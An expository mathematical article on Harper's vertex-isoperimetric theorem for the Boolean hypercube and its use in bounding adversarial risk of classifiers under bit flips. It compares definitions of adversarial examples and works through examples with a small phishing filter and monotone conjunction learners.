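# Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem and adversarial bit flips on the Boolean hypercube

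## Binary inputs, Hamming distance and error regions

Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem, which L. H. Harper proved in 1966, concerns how much a set of n-bit strings grows when we add every string that differs from some member in one bit. The growth depends on the set's shape as well as its size, and the theorem identifies the shapes that grow least for a given size. The name comes from a much older problem in the plane, where the circle has the shortest perimeter of all figures with a given area. For bit strings, the counterpart of the circle is a ball, which contains all the strings within a fixed number of bit changes of some centre.

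The theorem entered machine learning through the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that assigns labels) mislabel them. The best-known cases are images. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2014 with pairs of pictures that looked the same to a person but received different labels from a neural network. Spam filters and malware detectors are also vulnerable, and their inputs are often lists of yes-or-no features. For such inputs, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, used Harper's theorem to prove that if a classifier errs on 1% of uniformly random n-bit inputs, then for large n and for half of all inputs, changing about 1.17√n well-chosen bits is enough to cause an error. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 changes.

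### Strings, distance and balls

An input x is a string of n bits. In a malware detector, one bit might record whether a program requests network access; in a text classifier, it might record whether a certain word occurs. The 2^n possible strings form the Boolean hypercube, written {0,1}^n, in which two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. For n = 3, the hypercube is an ordinary cube with a string at each of its eight corners and an edge between each pair of neighbours.

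The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. Richard Hamming introduced it in 1950 in work on error-correcting codes. The strings 1100 and 1001 differ in the second and fourth positions, so their distance is 2, which is also the number of edges on the shortest path between them on the hypercube. Each bit flip counts equally, whatever the bit represents. An adversary who can flip up to r bits can therefore change an input to any string within distance r.

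The weight of a string is the number of ones it contains, and the strings of one weight form a layer. With four bits, the layers hold 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 strings, from 0000 at the bottom to 1111 at the top. A Hamming ball consists of all strings within a given distance of a centre, so the ball of radius 1 around 0000 has 1 + 4 = 5 members and the ball of radius 2 has 11. Most numbers are not the size of a full ball, so the term also covers a full ball together with part of the next layer, such as 0000, its four neighbours and two of the six strings of weight 2.

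### A classifier's mistakes as a set of strings

Two functions label the strings. The classifier h gives the label the machine outputs, and the ground truth c, which learning theorists also call the concept, gives the correct one. In the theory, c is defined on all 2^n strings, including those that no real source would produce.

Suppose four bits describe an email. The first is 1 if the message contains a link, the second if it asks for a password, the third if the sender is a stranger, and the fourth if there is an attachment. Suppose also that a message is phishing exactly when it contains a link and asks for a password, but the filter flags a message exactly when it has both features and comes from a stranger. The filter is then wrong on two strings, 1100 and 1101, which are the phishing messages from known senders. These strings make up the error region, the set of inputs x on which the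 filter's label h(x) differs from the true label c(x).

The risk, written μ, is the probability that a random unperturbed input lies in the error region. Under the uniform distribution, all strings are equally likely, so the risk is the fraction of strings in the error region. Here that is 2/16, or 12.5%. The table sorts all sixteen messages by their Hamming distance from the error region.

| Flips to the nearest mistake | Strings | Number | Share of the cube so far |
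|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1100, 1101 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0100, 0101, 1000, 1001, 1110, 1111 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 0000, 0001, 0110, 0111, 1010, 1011 | 6 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 0010, 0011 | 2 | 100% |

The r-expansion of a set consists of all strings within Hamming distance r of the set. The 1-expansion of this error region has eight members and the 2-expansion has fourteen. An adversary with a budget of r flips succeeds on exactly the inputs in the r-expansion, so the last column gives the adversarial risk for each budget. One flip raises the filter's error from 12.5% to 50%. The robustness is the mean number of flips to a mistake, which is the average of the first column over all sixteen strings, 24/16 = 1.5.

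The strings one flip away from 1100 are of two kinds. The message 1110 is phishing, and the filter catches it. A flip that makes the sender look familiar turns it into 1100, which is still phishing but gets through. This is what most people mean by evasion. The message 1000 is harmless, but a flip that makes it ask for a password also turns it into 1100. That flip changes the correct label to phishing, and the filter still lets the message through. Diochnos and colleagues count both cases because the filter misclassifies the final string in each. Other definitions in use do not count both.

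Once the error region is known, the calculation no longer needs h and c. It depends only on which strings are in the region and how quickly the region expands as more flips are allowed. A second filter with the same accuracy, also wrong on two messages in sixteen, might make its mistakes on 0000 and 1111. These strings are at opposite corners of the cube and share no neighbours, so the region expands to ten strings with one flip, compared with eight for the first filter, and to all sixteen with two. The first filter's mistakes are adjacent and form a small Hamming ball, made up of a centre and one string from the next layer. By Harper's theorem, no other pair of strings has a smaller expansion. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk that requires knowing the size of the error region but not its shape.

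### Why the square root of n sets the scale

The all-zeros and all-ones strings are n flips apart, but an adversary needs far fewer flips than a fixed fraction of n because random strings are not spread evenly between those two extremes.

The weight of a uniformly random string is the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Its mean is n/2. Each toss has variance 1/4 and the tosses are independent, so the weight has variance n/4 and standard deviation √n/2. In the eighteenth century, Abraham de Moivre calculated in *The Doctrine of Chances* that the number of heads in 3,600 tosses, which has standard deviation 30, falls between 1,770 and 1,830 with probability 0.682688. For 10,000 bits the mean is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so about 95% of strings have between 4,900 and 5,100 ones. By the Chernoff bound, in the form given in Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*,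 the weight differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2t²/n). This holds for every n and doesn't rely on a normal approximation. It follows that at most 0.07% of strings have a weight 2√n or more from the mean. For 10,000 bits, at least 99.93% of strings therefore have between 4,800 and 5,200 ones, out of a possible range of 0 to 10,000.

Most of the strings in a set that holds 1% of the cube must lie in this band, or in the corresponding band around some other centre, so most strings outside the set are at most a few multiples of √n flips from it. For example, the strings with about 4,883 ones or fewer make up 1% of the cube. A string in the middle layer is about 117 flips from this set, which gives the figure 1.17√n.

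If a classifier is wrong on only one 10,000-bit string, a typical input is about 5,000 flips from that string, because a random string differs from any given one in about half the positions. The gap between 5,000 and 117 is due to the number of strings in 1% of the cube, which has 3,009 digits. Zhao calls it surprising that a set with half of the cube, or even 1% of it, covers nearly all of the cube after an expansion that is small compared with n.

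As n grows, the required changes also become a smaller share of the input. At 1.17√n, they are 37 bits in 1,000 (3.7%), 117 in 10,000 (1.2%) and 370 in 100,000 (0.37%). Diochnos and colleagues checked the constant by direct calculation at these three lengths. They also proved a looser version for every n, with 1.52 in place of 1.17.

Flipping 117 positions chosen without looking at the string turns a uniformly random input into another uniformly random input, so the classifier still errs 1% of the time. The 50% figure describes what a well-informed adversary could achieve by choosing the flips to suit each input, and a test with random corruption will not reveal it.

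### What the result covers

The result holds for any classifier h and ground truth c that disagree on at least 1% of the strings, whether h is a neural network or a list of rules, and however much data it was trained on. If h equals c on every string, the error region is empty and, as Diochnos and colleagues note, no perturbation can succeed.

The result also shows only that a mistake exists within the budget for at least half of the inputs, and the proof gives no quick way to find it. Diochnos and colleagues state that the search might be computationally infeasible, and that their definitions assume an adversary with full access to the classifier, the ground truth and the distribution. A real attacker usually has less access. The number is an upper limit on robustness because it comes from the slowest-growing error region of a given size. No classifier with 1% error can do better, and many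 will do far worse.

The main weakness of the theorem about classifiers is that it applies only to uniformly random strings. In the NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), one referee pointed out that for images this assumption would mean fully random images, and another asked whether it could be relaxed. Diochnos and colleagues concede that their bounds do not cover the distributions that generate images, voices or other data of practical interest, and they present the work as a first step. They justify starting with uniform binary inputs by noting that learning theorists have long studied such problems, and that Gilmer and colleagues had already used a related argument to reach similar limits for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

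Applying the bound to an actual classifier requires the same definition of success, in which a string counts as a mistake only when h is wrong about that very string. The calculation also needs n and the risk, which must be the error rate on uniformly random strings. A detector that is right on 99% of the files in a test collection may have almost any error rate on random bits, so its test error cannot simply be used as the risk. Whether an attacker could find the flips in reasonable time is a separate question, and often a more pressing one for security.

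Finally, the data have to fit the uniform distribution. An email can be coded as 10,000 bits, one for each word in a vocabulary, with a 1 if the word occurs. A message with 200 different words then has 200 ones, while a uniform string of that length almost never has fewer than 4,800. Real messages therefore all lie in a region of the cube that has practically no probability under the uniform distribution. The 1.17√n bound allows a classifier to make all its errors outside that region.

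## Choosing what counts as an adversarial example

In the 1.17√n bound, an attack succeeds when the classifier mislabels the altered string. Many researchers use a different test, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that papers often leave the precise definition implicit. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. A classifier that makes no mistakes on any string has an adversarial risk of 0% under one common definition but can have a risk of 100% under two others.

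### Three tests and a stricter fourth

Suppose an adversary turns an input x into x' by flipping at most r bits. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example, which differ in the label they compare with the classifier's output h(x'). In the table, d(x, x') is the Hamming distance, Pr is the probability over a random input x, and ∃ means "there exists".

| Definition | h(x') must differ from | Adversarial risk with budget r |
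|---|---|---|
| Error region | c(x'), the true label of the altered input | Pr[∃x': d(x, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ c(x')] |
| Prediction change | h(x), the classifier's output on the original input | Pr[∃x': d(x, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ h(x)] |
| Corrupted instance | c(x), the true label of the original input | Pr[∃x': d(x, x') ≤ r and h(x') ≠ c(x)] |

Under each definition, robustness is the average over x of the smallest r for which such an x' exists. With a budget of 0, the only available x' is x itself, so error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk both equal the ordinary risk μ, and prediction-change risk is 0.

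Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition in their 2014 work on images. The corrupted-instance definition comes from research on damaged inputs, where the classifier has to recover the label of the clean original from a corrupted copy alone. Two of the definitions have other names in learning theory. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region definition "exact in the ball", because h must agree with c on every string in the Hamming ball of radius r around x. It calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball", because h must output c(x) throughout that ball.

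A stricter definition combines two of the tests. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, count x' as a success only if h(x') differs from both c(x') and c(x). They also subtract the ordinary risk to measure only the errors the adversary adds. With only two labels, h(x') can differ from both c(x') and c(x) only when these are equal, so the adversary has to leave the true label unchanged. With more labels, the true label can change. For example, altering a handwritten 3 into a genuine 5 that the classifier labels as an 8 passes both tests.

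The tests give different results for the phishing filter. A message is phishing if its first two bits (link and password request) are 1, but the filter flags it only if the third bit (unknown sender) is also 1.

| Change | What happens | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 → 1100 | Phishing now seems to come from a known sender, and the filter misses it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
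| 1000 → 1100 | A harmless message becomes phishing, and the filter misses it | yes | no | no | no |
| 1010 → 1110 | A harmless message becomes phishing, and the filter flags it | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1100 → 1110 | Phishing that the filter had missed now seems to come from a stranger, and the filter flags it | no | yes | no | no |

The filter classifies both 1010 and 1110 correctly, yet changing 1010 to 1110 counts as a successful attack under two of the definitions. Changing 1100 to 1110 corrects a mistake, and that also counts as a success under prediction change.

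With one flip, the adversarial risk of this filter is 50% under each of the three basic definitions, but the vulnerable messages are not the same under all three. The message 1000 is vulnerable only under the error-region definition, while 1010 is vulnerable only under the other two. If both conditions must hold, the risk is 25% after one flip and doesn't rise with a larger budget, because only the four phishing messages can count. The filter never flags a harmless message, so an adversary who starts from a harmless message can't meet both conditions.

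### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues identify two conditions that together make the three basic definitions equivalent. The first, which they call initial correctness, is that h(x) = c(x) on the original input. Comparing h(x') with h(x) is then the same as comparing it with c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance coincide. The second, truth proximity, is that c(x') = c(x) for every x' within the budget. Corrupted instance and error region then coincide, and so does the stricter combination before the subtraction. Photographs are the usual example of truth proximity, since a change too small for a person to see does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

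Some conditions matter more than others when they fail. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can disagree only on inputs that h misclassifies before any bits are flipped, so their risks never differ by more than the error rate μ. If h errs on 1% of inputs, the gap is at most one percentage point. The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions can disagree on any input whose true label can be changed with at most r flips, and on the Boolean hypercube that may be nearly every input.

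To see why, take a classifier that gives each of two labels to exactly half of the strings. For large n, at least 99% of the cube is within about 1.17√n flips of any set that contains half of it. This holds for the set of strings with each label, so at least 98% of inputs are within that many flips of both labels. One of the labels must differ from h(x), and one must differ from c(x), so the prediction-change risk and the corrupted-instance risk are both at least 98%.

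The argument doesn't use the accuracy of h, so it also applies when h = c. In that case, 1.17√n flips can change the true label of 98% of inputs, so truth proximity fails almost everywhere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a general form for prediction change that covers many other distributions and any number of labels, provided no single label takes up nearly the whole space.

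For uniformly random strings, a large prediction-change or corrupted-instance risk at this budget follows from both labels being common, so it is not evidence of a bad classifier. The error-region bound is more informative because it is based on the classifier's actual mistakes and disappears when there are none.

Real data may leave a gap between the classes. Gourdeau and colleagues show that, under the corrupted-instance definition, the risk can be 0 only if the r-expansion of the inputs with true label 1 does not meet the r-expansion of the inputs with true label 0. On the hypercube, this means that every input of one class is more than 2r flips from every input of the other. With a budget of 117 flips, the classes must be at least 235 flips apart. Uniformly random strings can't satisfy this for any r ≥ 1 unless c is constant, because a non-constant c gives some pair of neighbours different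 labels.

### A perfect classifier with a risk of 100%

Gourdeau and colleagues give a simple example in which the definitions disagree completely. A parity rule outputs 1 if the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd (or, in a variant, even). Flipping the bit at any one of those positions changes the label.

Suppose the ground truth is a parity rule and the classifier has learned it exactly, so h = c. One flip can turn any string x into an x' with h(x') ≠ c(x), so the corrupted-instance risk and the prediction-change risk are both 100% with a budget of one bit. But the classifier is also correct on x'. The error region is empty, so the error-region risk is 0 at every budget and the robustness is infinite.

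A classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong on half of all strings under the uniform distribution. Because its output never changes, its prediction-change risk is 0 and its corrupted-instance risk stays at 50% whatever the budget. By both measures it is more robust than the perfect classifier. With a budget of one flip, its error-region risk is 100%, because an adversary can always reach a string whose correct answer is 1.

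Parity is an extreme case because every string is next to the boundary between the labels. A milder form of the same effect appears in the literature on accuracy and robustness. Diochnos and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Tsipras and colleagues that correctness can provably conflict with robustness under the corrupted-instance definition. Suggala and colleagues object that people recognise images both accurately and robustly, so a general conflict between the two would be surprising. They attribute the confusion mainly to an inexact definition of adversarial perturbation. Parity gives their objection limited support, because the conflict there comes entirely from expecting the classifier to keep a label that is no longer correct.

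Corrupted-instance risk can also underestimate error-region risk. Suppose every incoming message is 1000, a harmless message with a link. No single flip makes the phishing filter flag it, so the corrupted-instance risk with a budget of 1 is 0. But flipping the second bit gives 1100, a phishing message that the filter misses, so the error-region risk is 100%. Neither risk bounds the other in general, so corrupted-instance risk can't serve as a cautious estimate of error-region risk.

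Requiring both conditions gives the parity classifier a risk of 0, as it should, but the test then ignores every mistake that arises because the true label has changed. Harper's lower bound on the size of the expansion also no longer gives a lower bound on the risk, because an attack's success now depends on c(x) as well as on the distance from x to the error region. For the phishing filter, the expansion reaches 100% of messages after three flips, while the combined risk remains at 25%.

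### Which labels one needs to know

Despite these problems, most practical testing uses the corrupted-instance definition. It requires only the true label c(x) of each original input, which the test set supplies, and h(x'), which anyone who can run the classifier can compute. The error-region definition also requires c(x'), the correct label of the adversary's altered input, which the test set does not supply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* adopts the corrupted-instance definition for this reason, describing error-region risk as typically not measurable.

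Current benchmarks follow the same practice. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares six measures of robustness, all of which check h(x') against the label of the original input. The most familiar is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both in their original form and under every allowed change. It equals 1 minus the corrupted-instance risk.

Nobody can check every allowed change to a large input. Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of one small greyscale picture of a digit at more than 10^200. Testers instead run a collection of known attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses AutoAttack, the collection behind the RobustBench leaderboard, and notes that the score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed.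 A score of 70% therefore means a corrupted-instance risk of at least 30%. The score doesn't measure how many of the successful attacks caused real mistakes, though for photographs and very small changes, probably nearly all of them did.

Prediction change needs no true labels, so it is the easiest definition to apply to a classifier whose training data are secret, but it measures only whether the output is stable. Mu and Lim raise a related puzzle about an input that the classifier gets wrong and a neighbour that it gets right. If we start from the neighbour, the original input is the adversarial example.

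If the ground truth is a formal rule, such as a specification that a program can check, a computer can find c(x') for any string x'. Otherwise someone has to examine the altered inputs and label them. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that human experts can often provide these labels, but the number of labels needed grows quickly. With 100 bits and a budget of three flips, the ball around a single input contains 166,751 strings. The corrupted-instance test may require running the classifier on all of them, and an exhaustive error-region test also requires the correct label for each.

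The assumption that every string has a correct label may fail for some of those strings. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters and asked people to classify them. Many of the characters looked meaningless to them. Restricting the questions to strings near real examples reduces the problem, but does not remove it when r is large.

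Diochnos and colleagues define risk as error-region risk, but allow that the other two might serve as approximations when c(x') is unknown. This seems right, though one then has to check how good the approximation is.

### Robustness of monotone conjunctions

To see how much the three definitions can differ on an ordinary learning problem, Diochnos and colleagues worked out each one for monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every variable in a chosen list equals 1. The phishing rule is a monotone conjunction with two variables, and the filter is one with three variables.

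Let the ground truth c and the classifier h both be monotone conjunctions, with m mutual variables that appear in both, u undiscovered variables that appear only in c, and w wrong variables that appear only in h. Their lengths are then |c| = m + u and |h| = m + w.

The rules can disagree in two ways. The classifier outputs 1 and the truth is 0 if all m + w variables of h equal 1 and at least one undiscovered variable equals 0, which has probability 2^(−m−w) · (1 − 2^(−u)). The opposite error has probability 2^(−m−u) · (1 − 2^(−w)). Adding them gives the risk:

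μ = (2^w + 2^u − 2) · 2^(−m−u−w)

For the phishing filter, m = 2, u = 0 and w = 1, so μ = 1/8, which agrees with the two mistakes in sixteen messages.

The theorems for robustness are as follows.

- Under prediction change, the robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).
- Under corrupted instance, it is between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.
- Under error region, it is infinite if h = c, and otherwise between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and 1 + min(|h|, |c|).

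The prediction-change formula follows from counting the zeros among the variables of h. A random string has |h|/2 of them on average. If there is at least one zero, h outputs 0, and the adversary must flip every zero to change the output. If there are none, h outputs 1 and one flip is enough. This second case has probability 2^(−|h|), which gives the formula's second term. The phishing filter has three variables, so its prediction-change robustness is 1.5 + 0.125 = 1.625 flips.

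The corrupted-instance definition gives nearly the same result for long rules. Almost every random string then has a true label of 0, so the adversary again has to make h output 1, which requires flipping every 0 among h's variables to 1.

An adversary who wants a real mistake has an easier job. The altered string has to satisfy one rule and violate the other, and satisfying the shorter rule takes fewer flips. On average, about half of its variables are 0 and need flipping. The longer rule usually fails already because one of its other variables is 0, and if it doesn't, one more flip breaks it. In the worst case, every variable of the shorter rule starts at 0 and the extra flip is also necessary, which gives the upper limit of 1 + min(|h|, |c|).

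The lower bounds in the theorems are loose, but robustness does scale differently under the three definitions. If the classifier has many more variables than the ground truth, robustness is proportional to |h|, the number of variables in the classifier, under prediction change and corrupted instance, but to |c|, the number in the ground truth, under error region. The budget that guarantees success on every input is |h| under the first two definitions and at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) under error region.

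### FIND-S and the Swapping Algorithm

Whether this gap matters depends on whether learning algorithms produce such overlong rules. Diochnos and colleagues tested two algorithms on strings of 100 bits.

FIND-S, a standard algorithm for learning conjunctions, begins with the longest possible rule, which requires all 100 variables to equal 1. For each training example with true label 1, it deletes every variable that equals 0 in that example, since the ground truth c cannot require a variable that was 0 when the label was 1. It ignores examples with true label 0. The algorithm never deletes a variable in c, so its rule is always at least as long as c.

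The experiment used 7,232 training examples per run. By the standard formula ln(N/δ)/ε, with N = 2^100 − 1 possible rules, this is enough to guarantee a risk of at most ε = 0.01 with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95 under any distribution. Diochnos and colleagues tried 30 lengths for the true rule, from 1 to 100 variables. For each length they made 500 runs, each with a new random true rule and a new training sample, and measured the robustness of the learned rule on 10,000 further random inputs.

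If the target has 20 variables, a random string satisfies it with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, so a sample of 7,232 contains no positive example in about 99.3% of runs. In those runs, FIND-S deletes nothing and returns all 100 variables. In the notation above, m = 20, u = 0 and w = 80. The risk is almost exactly 2^(−20), far below the permitted 1%, and a test on 10,000 random strings would usually find no errors.

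In a typical input, about 10 of the 20 variables that matter are 0. If the adversary changes them to 1, the correct answer becomes 1. The classifier still outputs 0, because about 40 of the 80 wrong variables are still 0. The adversary has caused a genuine mistake with about 10 flips.

Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the adversary has to make the classifier output 1. The classifier does so only on the string with 100 ones, which is about 50 flips away from a typical input. Its robustness under these two definitions is therefore five times its robustness against real mistakes. The ground truth also outputs 1 on that string, so an attack that succeeds under these definitions ends at an input that the classifier labels correctly.

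This adversary needs to know which variables matter, and for conjunctions these are not hard to find. The all-ones string satisfies every monotone conjunction, so someone who can query a rule can turn off one bit of that string at a time and see whether the output changes. 100 queries are enough to learn the whole rule. The error-region attack requires knowing which variables matter in the ground truth as well as in the classifier.

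For targets with 1 to 8 variables, FIND-S gets enough positive examples (about 28 per sample at length 8) to identify the target exactly, so the error-region robustness is infinite. Between 9 and 19 variables, it gets fewer positive examples as the target grows, and so deletes fewer variables from its initial guess, the full list of 100. From 20 variables on, it almost always returns the full list. The error-region robustness is then about |c|/2, or 25 flips for a target with 50 variables, while the other two definitions give about 50. At 100 variables the initial guess is the target, so the error-region robustness is infinite again, and the other two definitions still give about 50.

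The Swapping Algorithm produces short rules instead. It comes from Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning. At each step it uses random samples to estimate the accuracy of every rule it can reach by adding, deleting or swapping a variable. It then picks at random from the rules that are clearly better than the current one or, if there are none, from those that are about equally good, including the current one. With the permitted error set at 1%, it never uses more than 8 variables. It finds targets of up to 8 variables exactly and approximates longer ones with an 8-variable rule.

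The table gives the values for a 20-variable target, calculated from the structure of the two learned rules.

| | FIND-S | Swapping Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the learned rule | 100 | 8 |
| Risk | about 0.0001% | about 0.4% |
| Error-region robustness | about 10 flips | about 4 flips |
| Prediction-change robustness | about 50 flips | about 4 flips |
| Corrupted-instance robustness | about 50 flips | about 4 flips |

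For the Swapping Algorithm, the learned rule is the shorter of the two, so all three definitions depend on the same 8 variables. In the experiments, prediction change gave very slightly higher values than the other two definitions for long targets, because a misclassified input needs at least one flip under prediction change but none under the others.

FIND-S is the more robust algorithm under every definition here, but its advantage is 10 flips to 4 when only real mistakes count and 50 to 4 under the other definitions. The setting somewhat exaggerates this difference between definitions. Under the uniform distribution a long conjunction is almost never true, so the 100-variable rule almost always outputs 0, and stability measures favour classifiers that rarely change their output. On data with a reasonable share of positive examples, FIND-S would delete most of the wrong variables and the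 definitions would give closer results.

### Which definition to use

A bound calculated from the classifier's error rate requires the error-region definition. A published robust accuracy doesn't give that rate, because it already includes the effect of an attack and uses the original labels.

If the ground truth is unavailable, a prediction-change version still works, with the share of strings that receive a given output replacing the error rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues define a form in which the adversary aims for a particular output. For example, if a filter flags 1% of uniformly random strings, then for large n at least half of all strings are within about 1.17√n bit flips of a flagged string. This describes the filter's stability but doesn't show whether any of the changes produces an error.

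Gourdeau and colleagues advise choosing a definition based on where the data lie. The corrupted-instance definition suits problems with a strong margin, where the classes are far apart compared with the flip budget. The error-region definition suits problems where much of the probability lies near the boundary between classes. One can check a particular case by asking an expert to label, from scratch, a sample of altered inputs that count as successful attacks under the corrupted-instance definition. If the expert often agrees with the classifier, many of the supposed attacks have changed the correct label, and the budget is too large for that definition.

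In security, the attacker often has to preserve something. For example, a malware author has to keep the program malicious. When there are two labels, the combined test describes this aim most closely, but a valid error-region bound does not automatically apply to that test. To use the bound for evasion, one must also show that the flips leave the true label unchanged.

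## Harper's theorem and why Hamming balls expand least

A bound that holds for every classifier with a given error rate must cover the case where the error region expands least. Harper's theorem gives a least-expanding set of every size, including sizes that fall between two full Hamming balls.

### The simplicial order

The theorem relies on a particular ordering of the 2^n strings, which Leader (2025), in *Intersecting Families*, a set of lecture notes, defines as follows. Strings with fewer ones come first. If two strings have the same number of ones, find the first position where they differ, and the string with a 1 there comes first. This is the simplicial order. For four bits it runs:

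0000, 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001, 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111, 1111

The tie-break is alphabetical order applied to the positions of the ones. The string 1100 has ones in positions 1 and 2, and 1010 has them in positions 1 and 3, so 1100 comes first.

The first m strings in the order form an initial segment. The order lists all of each layer before starting the next, so every initial segment is a Hamming ball around the all-zeros string.

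Write N(A) for the 1-expansion of a set A, which consists of A and all its neighbours, and |A| for the number of strings in A. Harper's theorem then states:

If A is any set of n-bit strings and I is the initial segment with |A| strings, then |N(A)| ≥ |N(I)|.

In particular, if a set is at least as large as the full ball of radius s, then the set of all strings within one flip of it is at least as large as the full ball of radius s + 1.

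The result extends to larger budgets by applying the theorem repeatedly, because N(I) is also an initial segment. To see this, suppose I contains all the layers below layer k and part or all of layer k. Then N(I) contains all of layer k. A string with k + 1 ones belongs to N(I) if turning off one of its ones gives a member of I. Turning off the last 1 gives the earliest string in the order that we can reach this way, so we only need to check that one. Turning off the last 1 also never reverses the order of two strings in the same layer, so the strings of layer k + 1 that belong to N(I) are the first ones in that layer. We can therefore apply the theorem to N(A), then to the expansion of N(A), and so on. After r rounds, the r-expansion of A is at least as large as the r-expansion of I, so the same initial segment is the worst case for the adversary at every budget.

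### Eight strings in four dimensions

The four-dimensional cube has 16 strings. One set of 8 is the half-cube x1 = 0, which contains every string that begins with 0. Flipping the first bit of any other string puts it in this set, so the half-cube expands to all 16 strings with one flip.

The initial segment of size 8 contains 0000, the four strings with a single 1, and 1100, 1010 and 1001. Its expansion contains all 11 strings with at most two ones, along with 1110, 1101 and 1011. This makes 14 strings, all but 0111 and 1111. By Harper's theorem, no set of 8 strings has a smaller expansion.

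The difference comes from overlap. Each member of the half-cube has one neighbour outside it, and no two members share that neighbour, so 8 edges lead to 8 new strings. The initial segment has 12 edges leading out, but two of them lead to each new string, so it gains only 6. The overlap is much larger in high dimensions. With 10,000 bits, each string just outside a ball that holds about half of the cube has about 5,000 neighbours in the ball. One flip expands the ball from about 50% of the cube to about 51%, while a half-cube goes from 50% to 100%.

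The half-cube and the Hamming ball each consist of the points on one side of a flat cut through the cube. The half-cube's cut is perpendicular to one of the axes. Jiang and Yehudayoff (2018) point out in *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* that the ball's cut is perpendicular to the long diagonal from the all-zeros string to the all-ones string. They describe Harper's theorem as a discrete analogue of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that half-spaces have the smallest boundary when points follow a normal distribution in n dimensions. The direction of the cut matters a great deal on the cube, but not in the Gaussian case, because the normal distribution looks the same from every direction.

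### A proof by compression

Leader proves the theorem by compression, which replaces A step by step with sets of the same size that look more like an initial segment, without enlarging the neighbourhood. The proof is by induction on n. The case n = 1 is trivial, so we assume the theorem holds for strings of n − 1 bits.

We choose a position i and split A into the strings with a 0 there and the strings with a 1 there. Deleting position i from both groups gives two sets of (n − 1)-bit strings, A₀ and A₁. We replace A₀ and A₁ with initial segments of the same sizes, B₀ and B₁, then put position i back, with a 0 in the strings from B₀ and a 1 in the strings from B₁. The resulting set, B, is the compression of A along position i.

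To compare the neighbourhoods, consider a string with a 0 in position i. It belongs to N(A) if the rest of the string is in N(A₀), or if flipping position i gives a member of A, which means that the rest is in A₁. The same reasoning applies to strings with a 1 there, so

|N(A)| = |N(A₀) ∪ A₁| + |N(A₁) ∪ A₀|

and B satisfies the same formula. By the induction hypothesis, N(B₀) is no larger than N(A₀), and B₁ has the same size as A₁. Since N(B₀) and B₁ are both initial segments, one contains the other, and their union is only as large as the larger of the two. The union of N(A₀) and A₁ is at least as large as the larger of its two parts. The first term therefore can't increase, and neither can the second.

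The half-cube x1 = 0 illustrates this. Splitting it along position 2 gives two identical sets of three-bit strings, 000, 001, 010 and 011. Replacing each set with the initial segment of size 4, which is 000, 100, 010 and 001, and putting position 2 back gives 0000, 1000, 0010, 0001, 0100, 1100, 0110 and 0101. This set expands to 14 strings, while the half-cube expands to 16. Compressing along position 3 then replaces 0101 with 1001 and 0110 with 1010, which gives the initial segment of size 8.

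Every compression that changes the set moves strings to earlier places in the simplicial order. The sum of their places falls each time, so the process must stop. It ends with a set B that no compression can change.

B may still not be an initial segment. Suppose B lacks a string x but contains a later string y. If x and y had the same bit in some position i, they would be in the same group when we split along i, and compression would have put x in B before y. So x and y differ in every position. Since only one string differs from a given string in every position, x is the only missing string before y, and y is the only string in B after x. Therefore x and y are next to each other in the order, and B consists of every string up to y except x.

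Flipping every bit of every string reverses the simplicial order, so two strings that differ in every position can be consecutive only at the middle of the order. This leaves one exceptional set for each n, the first half of the order with its last string replaced by the string after it. In four dimensions, 0110 replaces 1001, and the set expands to 15 strings. In three dimensions, the exceptional set is the half-cube 000, 100, 010, 110, which expands to all 8 strings, while the initial segment of size 4 expands to 7.

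Leader treats the final comparison as clear, and *Isoperimetric inequalities*, a chapter of Cambridge lecture notes with the same proof, leaves it as an exercise. It follows by counting. The exceptional set reaches every string that the initial segment reaches, plus some further neighbours above the string that was swapped in, (n − 1)/2 of them if n is odd and n/2 − 1 if n is even. The initial segment therefore expands no more than the exceptional set, so the theorem holds at this size too and the proof is complete.

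### Full layers and a fraction of the next

To apply the theorem to a classifier, we need a formula for the size of N(I). The formula is simple for full balls but irregular when a layer is partly filled. In that case it depends on the Kruskal–Katona theorem, which gives the smallest number of neighbours that a set of strings of a given size in one layer can have in the layer above or below. Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, mention a result by Frankl, Matsumoto, Ruzsa and Tokushige that this minimum, suitably rescaled, approaches the Takagi function, which is continuous but has no slope at any point.

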